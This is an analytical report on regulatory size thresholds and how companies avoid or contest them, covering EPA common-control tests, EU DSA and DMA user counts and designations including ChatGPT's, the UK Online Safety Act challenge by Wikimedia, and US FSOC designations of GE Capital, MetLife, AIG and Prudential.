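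More than seven years had passed since Summit first asked whether it needed a permit. Summit probably didn't spread out its wells to avoid needing one, since wells have to be where the gas is. But under this reading, a company that owns every part of an operation can have the parts' emissions counted separately by placing them far enough apart. The EPA's 2019 guidance also relies on physical proximity alone, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*.

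### How much influence makes two firms one?

Common control is harder to judge when neighbouring facilities have different owners. Some landfills send gas from rotting waste to a separate company's plant next door, which turns it into electricity or fuel. The EPA (2015) found that one such pair in New Jersey was under common control, even though the ownership had changed during its inquiry. The agency had earlier defended in court a presumption that two facilities are under common control if they stand on land owned by the parent company of one of them. SCS Engineers' *The NWRA and SWANA React to EPA Region 2 Common Control Issue* reports that two waste-industry associations objected to the New Jersey decision, arguing that the firms were separate and that it could discourage investment in these projects.

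In a letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a proposed gas plant, the EPA (2018) narrowed its test for common control. It had previously treated the ability to influence another company as a possible form of control. It now requires "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other", and those decisions must affect whether air pollution rules apply or whether the other company complies with them. Ownership or a contract can provide this power. The EPA restated the test in October 2018 for another landfill, but state regulators don't have to follow it.

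The letter makes a good case against the old test. The Pennsylvania companies had separate owners, staff and managers. If regulators had treated them as one source, a landfill official would have had to certify the gas plant's compliance, at the risk of criminal liability, despite having no access to its equipment. The old test was also unpredictable, since the EPA's earlier decisions supported either answer.

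But the new test leaves more room for avoidance. The EPA gives the example of a buyer that must accept and process all of a supplier's output. The supplier's decisions affect how much the buyer produces and pollutes, but under the test the supplier doesn't control the buyer if the buyer decides how to run its equipment and whether to expand. A firm could use such a contract to keep a plant working for it without owning the plant, though the EPA warns against using the test to separate a source artificially.

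Investors create the same problem. Suppose a pension fund owns 20% of ten unconnected companies, each with sales of 10. If a 20% stake is enough for the companies' sales to be added together, the total is 100, and all ten face a rule meant for companies with sales above 50. If only a majority stake counts, the ten companies avoid the rule, but so does an owner who splits a business with sales of 90 in half, keeps 49% of each half, and controls both through loans and supply contracts.

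The narrower test now matters to companies that want a power plant next to their data centre. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, last updated on 1 October 2026, lists both 2018 letters as guidance. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, reads the page partly as a guide to keeping nearby sites' emissions from being counted together.

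One disputed example is a gas plant of about 500 megawatts that would supply only an adjacent data centre with a different owner. Earthjustice's *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* argues that such a plant is a "support facility" for the data centre. Under the 2018 letter, however, supporting another site is relevant to whether the two belong to the same industrial group, but doesn't by itself prove common control. Regulators would probably count the two sites' emissions separately unless one company could dictate the other's decisions about pollution.

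### Proving a motive or asking for information

Motives are hard to prove because the same conduct can have an innocent explanation. In Ratzlaf's case, the Supreme Court imagined a business owner who deposits $9,500 in cash twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Another owner might make the same deposits because she doesn't like leaving cash in the shop, and the bank couldn't tell the two apart from its records. Companies have even more possible explanations, since a firm might also set up a second company to limit liability or bring in a new partner.

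Telling people about a rule makes it easier to prove that they broke it knowingly. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks inform customers about the structuring offence, but it withdrew the proposal a year later. Ratzlaf's defence would have been much weaker if every bank he visited had given him that notice.

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. Article 13, as reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, says companies may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services in order to circumvent the Act's numerical thresholds. The words "in order to" suggest that the European Commission would have to prove a motive. But even if a company has split its services, the Commission can still impose these duties on it through a formal decision, called a designation.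 The Commission can also demand any information it needs once it suspects a split.

The ban is less useful against a company that says its services were always separate. According to Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action*, the Commission has already had to deal with claims that a single platform service was really several.

Disclosure duties help because an authority that sees two companies with 45 employees each has little reason to connect them. If every company had to list its owners and any contract that lets somebody else set its prices or choose its managers, the authority could count related companies together. It could catch false answers by comparing the disclosures with the contracts, which is easier than proving a motive. But French firms have reported false headcounts, which suggests that disclosure works only if somebody checks it and lying is heavily penalized.

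The duty would also have to start well below the main threshold, or it would never cover companies with sales of 45. If it applied to every company with sales of 20 or more, a business with sales of 90 would have to split into five companies to avoid it. The four extra companies would cost 8 a year to run, which is as much as the owner would save.

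## Who counts as a user, and how have platforms contested the count?

Under EU law, anyone who sees something on an online platform in a given month can count as a user, even without an account. Two EU laws put extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some companies have argued in court that part of their audience shouldn't count. Others have accepted the count but denied that it makes them dangerous or powerful, and these companies have mostly lost.

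### Two laws that use the same 45 million

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with harm to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Platforms and search engines in its top tier must assess the risks they create, undergo a yearly audit and share data with researchers. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition by restricting "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers.

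| | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No test | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year |
| Users in the EU | 45 million a month | 45 million end users a month and 10,000 business users a year, in each of the last three years |
| Above the numbers | The Commission designates the service | The company is presumed to be a gatekeeper but can rebut this |
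| Below the numbers | No designation | Designation is possible after an investigation |

The DSA threshold is about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5%, but the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) reports growth of only 2.7 million, too little to require a change. Platforms publish their own user counts every six months, as an average over that period, so they can't avoid the threshold by shrinking for a day, as banks do.

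A company that meets the DMA's thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. It can argue that, exceptionally, its service isn't an important gateway between businesses and customers, or that its position isn't secure. If the arguments seriously call into question the presumption that the company is a gatekeeper, the Commission can open an investigation before it decides. Otherwise it designates the company straight away.

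Article 3(8) of the DMA lets the Commission designate a company that misses one or more of the numerical thresholds. The Commission did so in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, which had 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The DSA gives the Commission no such power, so a service with 44 million users stays out of the top tier regardless of the risk it poses.

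### Why honest counts differ

The DSA counts a platform's "active recipients". EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines these as people who ask the platform to host information or are exposed to information there. This includes people who never log in, whom a platform can't easily count.

Suppose a website records 60 million phones and computers in a month, and 4 million of these turn out to be bots. If the average person uses 1.2 devices, the other 56 million belong to about 47 million people. If the average is 1.3, that falls to about 43 million. The operator doesn't know which average is right, but the number of users determines which rules apply to the site.

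Legislators accepted some of this uncertainty for the sake of privacy. Recital 77 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) doesn't require platforms to track individuals to count them. Platforms may leave out bots if they can do so without more tracking, so two platforms with identical audiences can lawfully report different numbers.

Users are also harder to count for mixed services, because the DSA may cover only part of what a company does. The company usually holds the only complete records, which gives it the same opportunity to underreport as the French firms that declared 49 employees, although outsiders can estimate a website's traffic.

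### Zalando and the shoppers who saw other sellers' goods

The German fashion site Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers in its Partner Programme. It is an online platform under the DSA only because of the outside sellers, since a shop that sells only its own stock doesn't host other people's information. Zalando argued that only visitors exposed to the partners' goods should count as users.

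More than 83 million people used Zalando's site each month. Zalando claimed that about 30 million of them counted, based on the value of its partners' sales, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. But people see many products that they don't buy. Zalando's own retail business brought in 64% of its sales value in 2024, according to Mediafax's *Zalando se confruntă cu justiția europeană*, leaving 36% for partners. If partners also supplied 36% of the products on display, someone who looked at ten random products would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one from a partner.

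The EU's second-highest court, the General Court, ruled against Zalando in September 2025. According to Courthouse News, the judges found that seeing a product page is enough to make someone an active recipient, and that shoppers often can't tell who the seller is until checkout. Since Zalando couldn't separate visitors who had seen partners' goods from those who hadn't, the Commission could count them all. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

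The ruling means that a platform gains nothing from keeping poor records, and that a shop's count can jump when its business model changes. The clothing company Shein was a retailer in the EU until June 2023, when it let outside sellers onto its site. By February 2024 it was reporting 108 million users. Many of them had probably shopped there before the change, when they didn't count as users.

### Stripchat's missing half

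When platforms first had to publish their numbers, in February 2023, Pornhub, YouPorn, OnlyFans, eBay and Telegram all reported fewer than 45 million users. In *Digital Services Act*, an article for the German news site Heise, Krempl called the adult sites' absence from the top tier surprising and reported that the Commission was checking. In December 2023 the Commission designated Pornhub and two other adult sites, XVideos and Stripchat.

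Stripchat's owner, Technius, declared 31.8 million users. It started with an estimate of more than 62 million unique visitors from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. Technius then subtracted 49% for "bounces", visits that end after a single page, as The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains.

The Commission rejected the deduction because Similarweb had already filtered out many bounces before counting unique visitors. If the 49% is a share of visits, there is also a problem with applying it to a count of people. For example, if 100 people each visit a site twice, leaving immediately the first time and staying the second, half of the visits are bounces, but all 100 people have used the site.

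Technius sued, and also challenged the Similarweb data it had itself chosen. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) intervened in the case and argued that the real dispute was about the deduction. On 14 October 2026 the General Court agreed with the Commission that Technius's method had "artificially" reduced the count, as reported by Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande*.

By then Similarweb had changed its method and put Stripchat's audience for the same period at 37.3 million, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). If that figure is right, Stripchat should never have been in the top tier. The court held that the new figure didn't matter, because the designation had to be judged on the information available when the Commission made it. The Commission had already ended the designation in 2025.

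The ruling is sensible, since otherwise platforms could challenge their designations whenever a data company updated its software. But it also shows how much the count depends on the software used to estimate it. If Similarweb's old method overstated other sites' audiences by the same proportion, a site with 28 million real users would have appeared to have more than 46 million.

Technius also complained that the Commission had never published a method for counting users. The General Court didn't think the Commission had to, because leaving platforms some freedom lets them choose a method that suits their service. Technius can still appeal on points of law. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that several similar challenges were pending when the case was heard.

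### Meta and TikTok win on the method

Services in the DSA's top tier pay a yearly fee for their supervision. The fee rises with the number of users, up to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. The European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026) gives a total of €54.8 million for 2025, or a little over €2 million per service on average. The fee gives even a platform with far more than 45 million users some reason to report fewer.

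To divide the 2023 fee among the companies, the Commission needed comparable user counts. The companies had used different methods and data, and some wanted theirs kept secret. So the Commission used data from Similarweb and Sensor Tower to make its own estimates for every service.

TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the company's own user count, or asked for more information if it had doubts. The General Court rejected this argument in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). It accepted that the Commission had good reason to doubt whether the companies' counts were consistent and could apply one method to all of them.

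TikTok won anyway, as did Meta in a parallel case, because the Commission had put its method in an annex to each fee decision. It should have used a delegated act, a form of EU legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court rejected the Commission's argument that setting out a detailed method in legislation would be "counter-productive" because it might need updating every year.

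Neither company got its money back immediately. The fee decisions remain in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). At the end of March 2026, both cases were under appeal and nine other fee cases were pending.

Under these judgments, the Commission must set out in legislation how it counts users before it can charge a fee of perhaps €2 million. Oddly, under the Stripchat judgment, it needs no published method to put a company in the top tier, where fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The difference comes from the DSA's wording, under which the Commission "shall" lay down a method for fees but "may" lay one down for designation. But the TikTok judgment also holds that the count must mean the same thing throughout the law.

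### Amazon and the danger of a big shop

Amazon declared more than 45 million users, according to the General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), and didn't contest the count. It argued instead that marketplaces don't create systemic risks, because they aren't connected to one another as banks are and one marketplace's failure doesn't bring down the rest.

The judges replied that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole, and a marketplace can create these on its own by reaching a large part of the population. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, agrees that systemic risk under the DSA no longer requires connections between companies, but thinks the comparison with bank supervision is still useful in other ways. The court also held that legislators had been free to set the threshold at 45 million users and that the number wasn't arbitrary.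 Amazon plans to appeal, according to Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA*.

Amazon's argument had some merit, though a court was unlikely to accept it. The number of users shows how many people a failure could hurt, but not how likely a failure is. A marketplace and a video site that each have 46 million users get the same extra duties, even if one is much more likely to spread illegal content.

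### Which services are gateways?

The DMA lets companies make Amazon's kind of argument before they are designated. Apple did this successfully for its messaging service iMessage, and Microsoft for its search engine Bing. Both services met the numerical thresholds, but in February 2024, after an investigation of about five months, the Commission accepted that neither was an important gateway between businesses and customers. Bing is still in the top tier of the DSA, which allows no such defence.

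ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, similarly argued that its market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was challenging established social networks. The General Court dismissed its case in July 2024. SpaceWar quotes the judges' finding that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young users in particular spent more time on it than on other networks.

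ByteDance appealed. On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended that the court reject the appeal. In his view, the fact that TikTok's users also use other networks doesn't by itself show that TikTok isn't an important gateway. The judges have yet to rule, but they follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

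Meta took the more direct route of changing the platform itself with Marketplace, the part of Facebook where people sell things. It tightened its controls on businesses selling there, and some lost a place to sell. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, and the Commission dropped the designation in 2025. The General Court later annulled the original designation, finding the Commission's reasoning hypothetical and incomplete, but upheld the one for Meta's Messenger, as 24 часа's *Съдът на ЕС* reports.

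### ChatGPT and other new arrivals

The Commission designated WhatsApp under the DSA in January 2026. Private messaging doesn't count as an online platform, but WhatsApp also has Channels, which let a person or organisation broadcast to any number of followers. A messaging service can therefore have far more than 45 million users in the EU and still fall below the threshold if few of them follow channels.

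On 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the games platform Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of very large platforms and search engines, bringing the total to 28. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine. All three had declared more than 45 million users and have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

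Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* took the figures from the companies' own disclosures:

| Service | Declared monthly users in the EU | Margin above 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million | 254% |
| Reddit | At most 57.2 million | 27% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 4% |

Roblox could probably have found a reason to subtract 4% from its user count, but it didn't. This suggests that some companies count honestly even when it is against their interests, or that they don't think a small reduction is worth a dispute with the Commission. A service that wants to leave the tier has to stay below 45 million users for a whole year.

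ChatGPT is a mixed service, like Zalando. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites, which ChatGPT didn't originally do. The Commission now calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers questions partly by searching the web. The 159.1 million figure covers only its search users, who are just part of its audience (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

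The distinction doesn't affect whether ChatGPT, at 159 million, is in the top tier, but it could matter for a smaller chatbot. Suppose one has 60 million users, of whom 50 million get at least one answer based on a web search each month. If its developer makes the model search less often, the 50 million might fall to 40 million without anyone leaving. The chatbot would then drop below the threshold, although many of the risks would be the same.

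The Commission concluded in its 2025 review that 45 million users was the right threshold and that the existing categories could accommodate new technology. But it added that generative AI might change this conclusion by its next review, due in November 2027.

### Would Wikipedia turn British readers away?

The UK's Online Safety Act also has a top tier, Category 1. Under rules made in 2025, it covers services with more than 34 million UK users and an algorithm that recommends content. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share content with one another.

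The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged these rules in the High Court. It feared that Wikipedia would end up in Category 1 alongside the big social networks. Category 1 services must offer adult users identity verification and let them filter out unverified users. Wikimedia argued that this could let vandals block unverified volunteers from correcting their edits.

The court heard that Wikipedia could stay out of Category 1 by cutting its UK audience by about three quarters or disabling some of its features. Cutting the audience would deny millions of people access to an encyclopaedia because of a rule aimed mainly at social media. It would be a real limit on size, like a bank's decision to stop growing to stay under a threshold, but it would bring little or no gain in safety.

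The High Court dismissed Wikimedia's challenge in August 2025. The judge stressed that the ruling didn't give the government or Ofcom, the regulator, permission to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia's work. Ofcom hadn't yet decided whether Wikipedia was in Category 1, and Wikimedia could return to court if the duties proved unworkable.

### What a better count would fix

An independent count would prevent disputes like the one over Stripchat's 49%, where the company had an interest in a low figure and did the subtraction itself. An independent count wouldn't necessarily be accurate, though. Similarweb had no obvious stake in the case, but its estimate fell by 40% when it changed its method. A published method would make errors easier to find and treat competitors alike, and the Commission may have to write one because of the fee judgments.

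In Zalando's case, nobody could count the right people until the judges had decided what "exposed" meant. Better records could now show how many visitors saw only Zalando's own goods, but excluding them probably wouldn't bring its count below 45 million.

Amazon, ByteDance and Wikimedia objected that the size of a service's audience doesn't prove that the service is dangerous or powerful. Even a perfect count would not have answered this objection, because the flaw is in the measure itself. The DMA lets the Commission correct for the flaw in both directions, as it did by exempting Bing and designating iPadOS, but each decision took months of investigation, whereas the DSA is quicker because it makes no such correction.

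## What happens when officials, not a number, decide who is in the top tier?

When officials decide who is in the top tier, a firm has no number to stay below, but it can fight their decision in court or wait for new officials. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Companies it places there are usually called nonbank SIFIs, short for systemically important financial institutions.

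The Council has designated four of them: GE Capital (General Electric's finance arm) and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife. All four have since left the tier, and the Council has added no others since December 2014. GE Capital left after halving its assets. AIG and Prudential changed much less before the Council removed them, and MetLife left by suing.

### How the Council designates a company

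Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives officials this power. Before the Act, a company could be large enough to endanger the financial system and still escape the rules for big banks, as AIG did until it needed a government rescue in 2008.

The law lets the Council designate a company if the company's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or if its size, connections or mix of activities could do so. The Council relied on the first ground for GE Capital. Under its guidance, a company was in distress if it was in imminent danger of insolvency or default, so the Council had to assume the company was close to collapse and consider how that would affect everyone else.

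The Council must consider ten factors, including how much the company borrows, how much it relies on short-term funding, its dealings with other large financial firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The law sets no weights or cut-offs for these factors, unlike the 13 indicators that determine a large bank's capital surcharge.

The Council's March 2026 proposal for new guidance describes a procedure that has mostly stayed the same since 2019:

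1. The Council reviews the company using public information and other regulators' records. It must notify the company at least 60 days before voting on whether to go further.
2. In an in-depth review, the Council asks the company for its own data, such as its funding terms and what it owes to whom.
3. The Council votes on a proposed designation, and the company can demand a hearing.
4. After any hearing, the Council votes again. If it designates the company, the company can ask a federal court to overturn the decision.

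Both designation votes require approval from two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary. The Council must review each designation at least once a year and cancel it, by the same majority, if the company no longer meets the legal test. When all ten voting seats are filled, any four members, or the Treasury Secretary alone, can block a designation or its cancellation.

Under its 2012 guidance, the Council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of several other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. But it could also review a company that fell below these thresholds, so shrinking to $49 billion in assets didn't guarantee that a company would avoid review.

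### GE Capital sells most of its businesses

The Council designated GE Capital on 8 July 2013, mainly because of how it borrowed. GE Capital had $43 billion of commercial paper outstanding, more than any other company in the US market. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors and keep replacing as it falls due. Many of the buyers of GE Capital's paper were money market funds, where people keep cash they expect to get back in full.

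If GE Capital couldn't repay, some of these funds would lose money. Their customers might then withdraw from other funds too, and those funds would have to stop lending to banks and other companies. GE Capital might also have to sell its loans in a hurry, which would push down the value of similar loans held by banks.

The Federal Reserve already supervised GE Capital because the company owned savings institutions. Designation gave the Federal Reserve more powers and meant that GE Capital couldn't end the supervision just by selling those institutions. Deutsche Bank had taken Taunus, its US holding company, out of the bank capital rules by moving one small bank, but a similar move wouldn't have freed GE Capital from supervision.

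In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. It asked the Council to cancel the designation on 31 March 2016, and GE (2016) published these figures in a summary of the request:

| | 2012 | Early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
| Cash and similar investments | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |
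| Money market funds holding its commercial paper | 51 | 0 | −100% |
| Exposure of G-SIBs to GE Capital | $19 billion | $5 billion | −71% |
| Derivatives (notional) | $303 billion | $299 billion | −1% |

GE Capital had got rid of about $272 billion in assets. The largest single piece was Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets, which became a separate company. GE Capital also sold about $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing businesses and $50 billion of commercial property loans and investments. It kept the parts that supported General Electric's industrial business, such as aircraft leasing.

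The Council voted to release GE Capital on 28 June 2016, less than three months after the request. It concluded that trouble at the company was now much less likely to spread (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016).

Some of the risk had only moved, because other companies now owned the loans and General Electric had guaranteed or taken over nearly all of GE Capital's debt. Creditors were safer as long as General Electric was healthy, but the Council acknowledged that the guarantee would help less if both companies got into trouble at once. GE Capital had also replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with a single line from General Electric, which had its own lines from 44 institutions.

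Still, GE Capital did change how it funded itself. In 2012 it had 58 cents in cash for every dollar of short-term funding. By early 2016 it had more than five dollars, enough to repay all its short-term lenders without selling any loans.

### Was it designation or strategy?

General Electric attributed the change mainly to its own strategy. The Council lists four reasons the company gave in April 2015:

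- The market had changed for large finance companies that rely on borrowing from other institutions.
- Earlier deals, including Synchrony's share offering, suggested that some of the assets would be worth more to other owners.
- It was a good time to sell.
- A smaller GE Capital would fit better with the industrial business.

None of these reasons mentions the Council, though the first could include the cost of tighter regulation. General Electric also had an incentive to emphasise strategy in its request for release, because the Council might have worried that a company that sold businesses only to escape supervision would rebuild them afterwards.

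The timing suggests that designation had some influence. GE Capital began selling assets in 2013, the year the Council designated it. In early 2015 it started meeting regulators' staff to discuss its plans and how they would reduce the risk it posed. It also cut the number of its legal entities and largely separated its US and foreign operations. The Council had criticised GE Capital's complexity in 2013, so designation probably influenced this reorganisation more than it influenced the sales.

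Banks near a surcharge threshold cut their notional derivatives at year-end because this is cheap and lowers their score. GE Capital left its own almost unchanged and gave up profitable businesses instead, which suggests that it wasn't simply trying to improve its numbers.

But designation can't be the whole explanation, since the three insurers were designated too and none of them sold half its assets. General Electric could leave finance and still make jet engines and turbines, while the insurers had no other business to rely on. Designation probably made General Electric sell faster and influenced how it reorganised what was left, but the company had other good reasons to sell, so we shouldn't attribute all $272 billion to the Council.

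### MetLife goes to court

The Council designated MetLife in December 2014. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, MetLife was the only one of the four companies to sue. It had to show that the Council's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for challenging a US agency's decision.

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled MetLife's designation on 30 March 2016. Her order in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) accepted two of the company's claims and part of a third. Her opinion was unsealed about a week later. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed'* (2016) reported that she had faulted the Council for not analysing how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress.

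She gave three main grounds:

- In its 2012 guidance the Council had undertaken to consider a company's vulnerability to distress. It then designated MetLife without doing so.
- The guidance had also defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption severe enough to significantly damage the wider economy. The Council didn't hold its predictions about MetLife to that standard.
- The Council had deliberately left out what designation would cost MetLife.

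The Council could have changed its approach if it had explained why. American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council* quotes Collyer's objection that the Council "insists that it changed nothing". She didn't find that MetLife was safe, so in principle the Council could have tried again with better reasons.

The Council made a reasonable case in its brief to the court (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2015) that the law didn't require it to assess a company's vulnerability first. The legal test is whether a company's distress *could* threaten the financial system, which seems to assume that the distress occurs.

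According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, the Council thought the cost to MetLife was irrelevant to whether the company's collapse would endanger anybody else. Collyer replied that without considering costs, the Council couldn't know whether designation did more harm than good.

Whether stricter supervision of an insurer is worth its cost depends partly on how likely the insurer is to fail. To use invented numbers, suppose its collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and stricter supervision would halve the chance of collapse. If that chance would otherwise be one in 1,000 each year, stricter supervision is worth $250 million a year. If it would be one in 100,000, stricter supervision is worth only $2.5 million a year, which is probably less than it costs. A regulator who ignores the probability of collapse can't tell these two cases apart.

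Nobody can estimate the probability of a firm's collapse well. Few people in 2006 would have expected AIG to need a rescue two years later. If regulators had to prove that a collapse was likely before acting, they would tend to miss the failures that surprise everyone.

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, saying it reduced oversight of one of the world's largest and most connected financial companies, Courthouse News reported. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, replied in The Washington Times (2016) that the Council had written the requirements itself and that agencies should follow their own rules. Scott's argument seems right on vulnerability, because a company can't prepare for a review if the reviewer is free to ignore its published method. It is weaker on costs, which the Council had never promised to consider.

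MetLife had not yet split up when it won its case. In January 2016 it had announced a plan to separate much of its US retail business, which sold life insurance and annuities to individuals, citing the risk of higher capital requirements as one reason. It completed the separation in August 2017, when the business became an independent company called Brighthouse Financial.

MetLife went ahead with the split more than a year after the court had cancelled its designation. It may have had other reasons for splitting. But the government's appeal was still open in August 2017, so MetLife may also have been protecting itself in case it lost. The Council later dropped the appeal after a change of administration, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026).

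### AIG and Prudential leave without halving

| Company | Designated | Released | Route | Condition on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote | About half its former size |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court order | Still whole, with a separation planned |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote | Smaller, but still a very large insurer |
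| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote | Still one of the largest US insurers |

AIG had sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses but remained a large, varied insurer. Prudential changed even less. Both left the top tier under the Trump administration, which was more sceptical of designation than its predecessor.

Officials could reasonably decide that the original designations had been mistakes, because an insurer's customers mostly can't withdraw their money overnight the way holders of commercial paper can by refusing to renew it. The early release therefore doesn't prove that the Council let dangerous companies go.

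But the two releases weakened the incentive to shrink. GE Capital's case suggested that a company could lose its designation by reducing the risks the Council had identified, while Prudential's suggested that it could wait for a Council with a different view. A company that expects an election to change its status has little reason to sell profitable businesses first.

### The guidance changes with the administration

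The law on designation has stayed the same since 2010, but the Council has twice replaced its guidance on how to use it and has proposed to do so again. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that these changes have followed changes of administration.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to regulate the risky activity before designating a company? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs against benefits? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
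| Assess how likely the company is to get into trouble? | Yes, according to the MetLife ruling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage to the economy |

The 2019 version turned two of the court's criticisms into policy by having the Council weigh the costs of designation and assess the likelihood of distress. The Council would also designate a company only if other regulators couldn't deal with the risky activity across the whole market. The 2023 version removed these steps and took effect on 16 January 2024, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023).

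On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to start with risky activities "rather than single out individual firms" (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*).

There is a good argument for trying to regulate a risky product before designating individual firms. If the Council designates one of three insurers that sell the same product, the other two can sell it more cheaply and may take over the risky business. A rule for the product would cover all three, but the Council can only recommend such a rule to other agencies. If an agency has no authority over the product or doesn't want to act, the Council ends up considering designation later anyway.

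The proposed cost-benefit test would be hard to apply because the Federal Reserve decides which rules a designated company must follow only after the Council has designated it. The Council would therefore have to weigh the costs of rules that haven't been chosen yet. For a company that behaves much like a bank, the proposal would let the Council use the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets as a guide, but it offers no similar guide for an insurer.

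The law firm Debevoise expects the proposal to "lengthen and narrow the path to designation" (*Back to the Future*, 2026). The Council concedes that starting with activities and weighing costs may delay action against a threat that designation would have handled better, but it thinks the benefits justify this risk.

The proposal would also make it harder for a future Council to change course. In 2023 the Council put its methods for analysing risk in a separate document that it could revise without asking the public. The proposal would move those methods into the guidance itself, which the Council has promised not to amend without public comment. A later Council that departed from them without seeking comment could expect to lose in court, as the Council did against MetLife.

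The proposal wasn't final by the end of September 2026, so the 2023 guidance still applied. In July the Council heard a presentation on the public comments and said it would keep working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). For the 29 September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists votes on the Council's budget and the minutes of its last meeting, but none on the guidance.

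The written guidance may matter less than these reversals suggest. The charter of the Council's designations committee requires it to meet every quarter, but it didn't meet at all between December 2019 and July 2024, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a report by the inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies. The Council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Other committees were still monitoring risks, and the auditors found no failure to carry out the law.

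That period covers the last year of the first Trump administration and most of the Biden administration. The officials who removed the 2019 obstacles didn't designate anyone either. They may have thought no company was dangerous enough, or they may have expected a long lawsuit and a successor who would undo their work.

### Does discretion stop threshold gaming?

Discretion defeats most of the easier ways to avoid a threshold. A company can't escape by cutting its borrowing for a day in December, because the Council can look at its borrowing during the rest of the year. Declaring 49 employees doesn't work either, because no single number decides the case.

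Changing legal form doesn't help much either. In December 2015 General Electric absorbed the company that the Council had designated and moved its businesses into a new one, and the designation passed to the new company. Under the proposed guidance, any nonbank that bought more than half of a designated company's assets or liabilities would also come under supervision. A company could still split into three equal parts, none of which would be covered automatically. But if the parts were truly independent, each would probably be less dangerous than the original.

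The European Commission can designate platforms that miss a numerical threshold, as it did with iPadOS, and it can also move AI models that fall below a compute threshold into the stricter tier.

A company facing a discretionary decision can instead contest the officials' judgement, which offers more grounds for challenge than a count does. MetLife only had to show that the Council's reasons were inconsistent with the Council's own guidance, not that the company was smaller than the Council thought. The more carefully officials describe how they will decide, the more easily companies can predict the outcome, but the more easily they can also find such inconsistencies.

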